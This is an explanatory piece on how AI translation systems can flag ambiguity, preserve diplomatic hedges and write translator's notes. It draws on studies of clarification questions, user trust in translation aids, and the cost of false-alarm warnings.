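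Lerner and Yvon don't report whether the nuances Gemma described were real. A small model may well offer options routinely, even for a plain sentence like "The summit opens on Monday". But the new prompt ruled out all warnings, including any useful ones. Developers could instead ask for the translation and any notes in separate fields, score only the translation, and set each application to show or hide the notes.

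Without such an instruction, models also tend not to mention ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" without a year. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked to judge them, but almost always just answered when asked for an answer. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

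The models asked clarifying questions even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages. If translation works the same way, giving a model the whole speech could improve its translation but also make it less likely to mention any ambiguity that remains. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, which would explain the pattern, but they didn't test this.

### Five forms of output

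Suppose a government says of an oil spill, "Nous acceptons notre responsabilité", which leaves open whether it accepts legal liability. A model could handle this in at least five ways.

| Form | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally ambiguous translation | "We accept that we must answer for this." | May sound more dramatic than the French |
| Original word in brackets | "We accept our responsibility [responsabilité]." | Means little to readers without French |
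| Two renderings | "We accept our responsibility/liability." | Nobody can quote it as a sentence |
| Translator's note | "We accept our responsibility." Note: "The French word can also mean legal liability." | Takes up space, and readers may skip it |
| Question to the user | "Does 'responsabilité' mean legal liability here?" | The user may not know |

An equally ambiguous translation is best when it sounds natural, because it leaves readers with the same uncertainty as the original audience. For example, "devrait" can be translated as "should" in "The minister should sign on Friday", since both words can express either a forecast or advice.

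*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the other forms most fully. GPT-4o generated Spanish and Japanese sentences containing something hard to translate, along with seven English versions of each. One version was an ordinary translation, and the others used techniques such as adding a note, borrowing the foreign word, paraphrasing or offering several options. In 1,950 rankings, bilingual raters placed versions with a note highest on average and versions with a borrowed word lowest, often because the foreign word made the translation seem unfinished. Offering options worked best where one language has a more specific word than the other.

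Verb forms, the category closest to the French conditional, were an exception. For these, the raters preferred a version that adapted the wording to English. This supports fixing a hedge in the translation before explaining it in a note.

The raters could read the originals and didn't need the notes, so their preference doesn't show that someone without Spanish or Japanese would understand them. They also judged single sentences, and one note after a sentence is much less of a burden than thirty in a speech. When Bremerman and colleagues asked them to imagine a film translation, notes became less popular but still ranked highly, though the researchers suspect that some raters ignored the scenario.

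Offering several translations can also suggest ambiguity that isn't in the source. For a Spanish sentence about a long "sobremesa", the conversation after a meal, GPT-4o's version with options gave a long after-dinner "conversation/afternoon/ meal time", but these aren't three meanings of the word. In a diplomatic text, a false alternative could make a clear commitment look negotiable. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) adds that answers covering several readings tend to be long and often don't state which reading each part assumes.

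### Asking the person who requested the translation

DeepL, a translation company, launched its Clarify feature in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). The feature asks users about unclear passages. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes questions about gender, formality and words with several meanings. The developers group the questions to avoid repeating them, and they cut the waiting time from 20 seconds in the first prototypes to about two. They report that customers feel more confident, but they give no figures on whether the translations improved.

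People may not want to answer questions about which reading is meant. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) reports that users rarely turned to the tools an older program gave them for choosing between readings, and overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation, even when it was imperfect. Those tools exposed a lot of grammatical structure, so a plain question might work better.

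A model can usefully ask about an ambiguous word when users are translating their own words or can check what the speaker meant, as a minister's press officer could with "responsabilité". Someone reading the statement on X could only replace the model's guess with their own, so they need to see the alternative translations. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) describes a similar feature in Google Translate, which offers alternative wordings with tips on when and why to use each one.

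### What people do with warnings

Published studies offer little direct evidence on whether people understand a note about a politician's hedge. The closest experiment is about health advice. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each participant saw 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance next to the English and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Ten of the translations were safe. The participants then received one of four kinds of help and decided again.

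| Help | Correct final decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones, as a share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The questions and answers came from *AskQE*. All the methods except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights appeared in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. Instead, *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (2025) proposes highlighting uncertain words in the source and suggesting replacements. A press officer in Paris could then change "devrait" before publishing the statement.

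The language model's explanations most resemble translator's notes. Participants found them as helpful as the table and the back-translation, but the explanations more often led them to abandon a correct decision. A plausible note can therefore mislead people who have no way to check it. The comparison is limited because the participants knew the source language. Readers of a foreign speech usually know only the target language, so a back-translation into French would not help them.

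Readers are also unlikely to suspect a lost hedge on their own. Carpuat and colleagues report that awkward wording tends to reduce trust in a translation more than errors in meaning do. Highlighting key words in both texts can help people understand a difficult translation, but the evidence for this doesn't come from diplomatic language either.

### The French minister's sentence with its note

The closest English version of "Nous pourrions être amenés à réexaminer notre participation" among those compared at the start is "We might be led to reconsider our participation." "Might" and "reconsider" match the French well and need no note.

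"Be led to" is harder, because an English reader might wonder who is leading France. A short note can prevent that misunderstanding:

> We might be led to reconsider our participation.
>
> *Translator's note: "Be led to" translates "être amenés à", a common French phrase that suggests pressure from events. The minister names none here.*

The note explains a phrase and makes a claim that a French speaker could check. A note saying "France is hinting that it may leave" would be much worse, because it is a political judgment that a reader could easily mistake for a fact about French. The judgment could be true, and a diplomat who knows the ministry's habits might reach it too. If the model has written "We will reconsider" and the French was softer, it should correct the translation rather than explain the difference in a note.

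### The costs of warning too often

Suppose a model translates 1,000 sentences, of which 50 need a note. It flags 40 of those, but also one in five of the other 950. Readers get 230 notes, and only 17% are useful. If the model wrongly flags only one in fifty of the 950, readers get 59 notes, and 68% are useful. The false alarm rate has this large an effect because most sentences are clear. Su and Cardie found that most of their models called too many clear questions ambiguous, so a developer who simply turned on warnings could get a result close to the first.

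Live subtitles have no room for a full note. The one above takes about five seconds to read, and the minister may have moved on by then. A small mark beside the doubtful word, with the explanation in the transcript, would be more practical. But if the doubt is about whether a treaty has been signed, the subtitle should show it immediately, for example as "We have signed [audio unclear]".

Notes can also be biased as a group even when each is accurate. If a platform explains that one government's "regret" is not an apology but adds no note to a rival's identical wording, only the first government looks evasive. The platform should apply the same criteria to both and regularly compare how often it adds notes to each side's statements. It should also label the notes as the model's, so that nobody mistakes them for the speaker's own clarification.

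### When a note is worth its space

A note is worth adding when no natural translation preserves the hedge, tone or ambiguity and the loss could change what the reader believes the speaker said or committed to. The note should give the alternative reading in a sentence or two, without commenting on the speaker's motives. If the model can't identify the alternative reading, it should mark the passage as uncertain and recommend checking the original.

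By this rule, "The minister should sign on Friday" needs no note because the English is as ambiguous as the French. "We accept our responsibility" needs one because a court or an insurer might care about the other meaning. A routine "vous" needs no note, but a French translation of an American president's insult may need one if "tu" would make it sound more contemptuous than the English.

The minister's "might be led to" is less clear-cut. An allied embassy should get the note, because officials there may study every word. On a social network, readers could tap a small mark to see the note. A headline has no room for it, so the editor should at least keep the "might".
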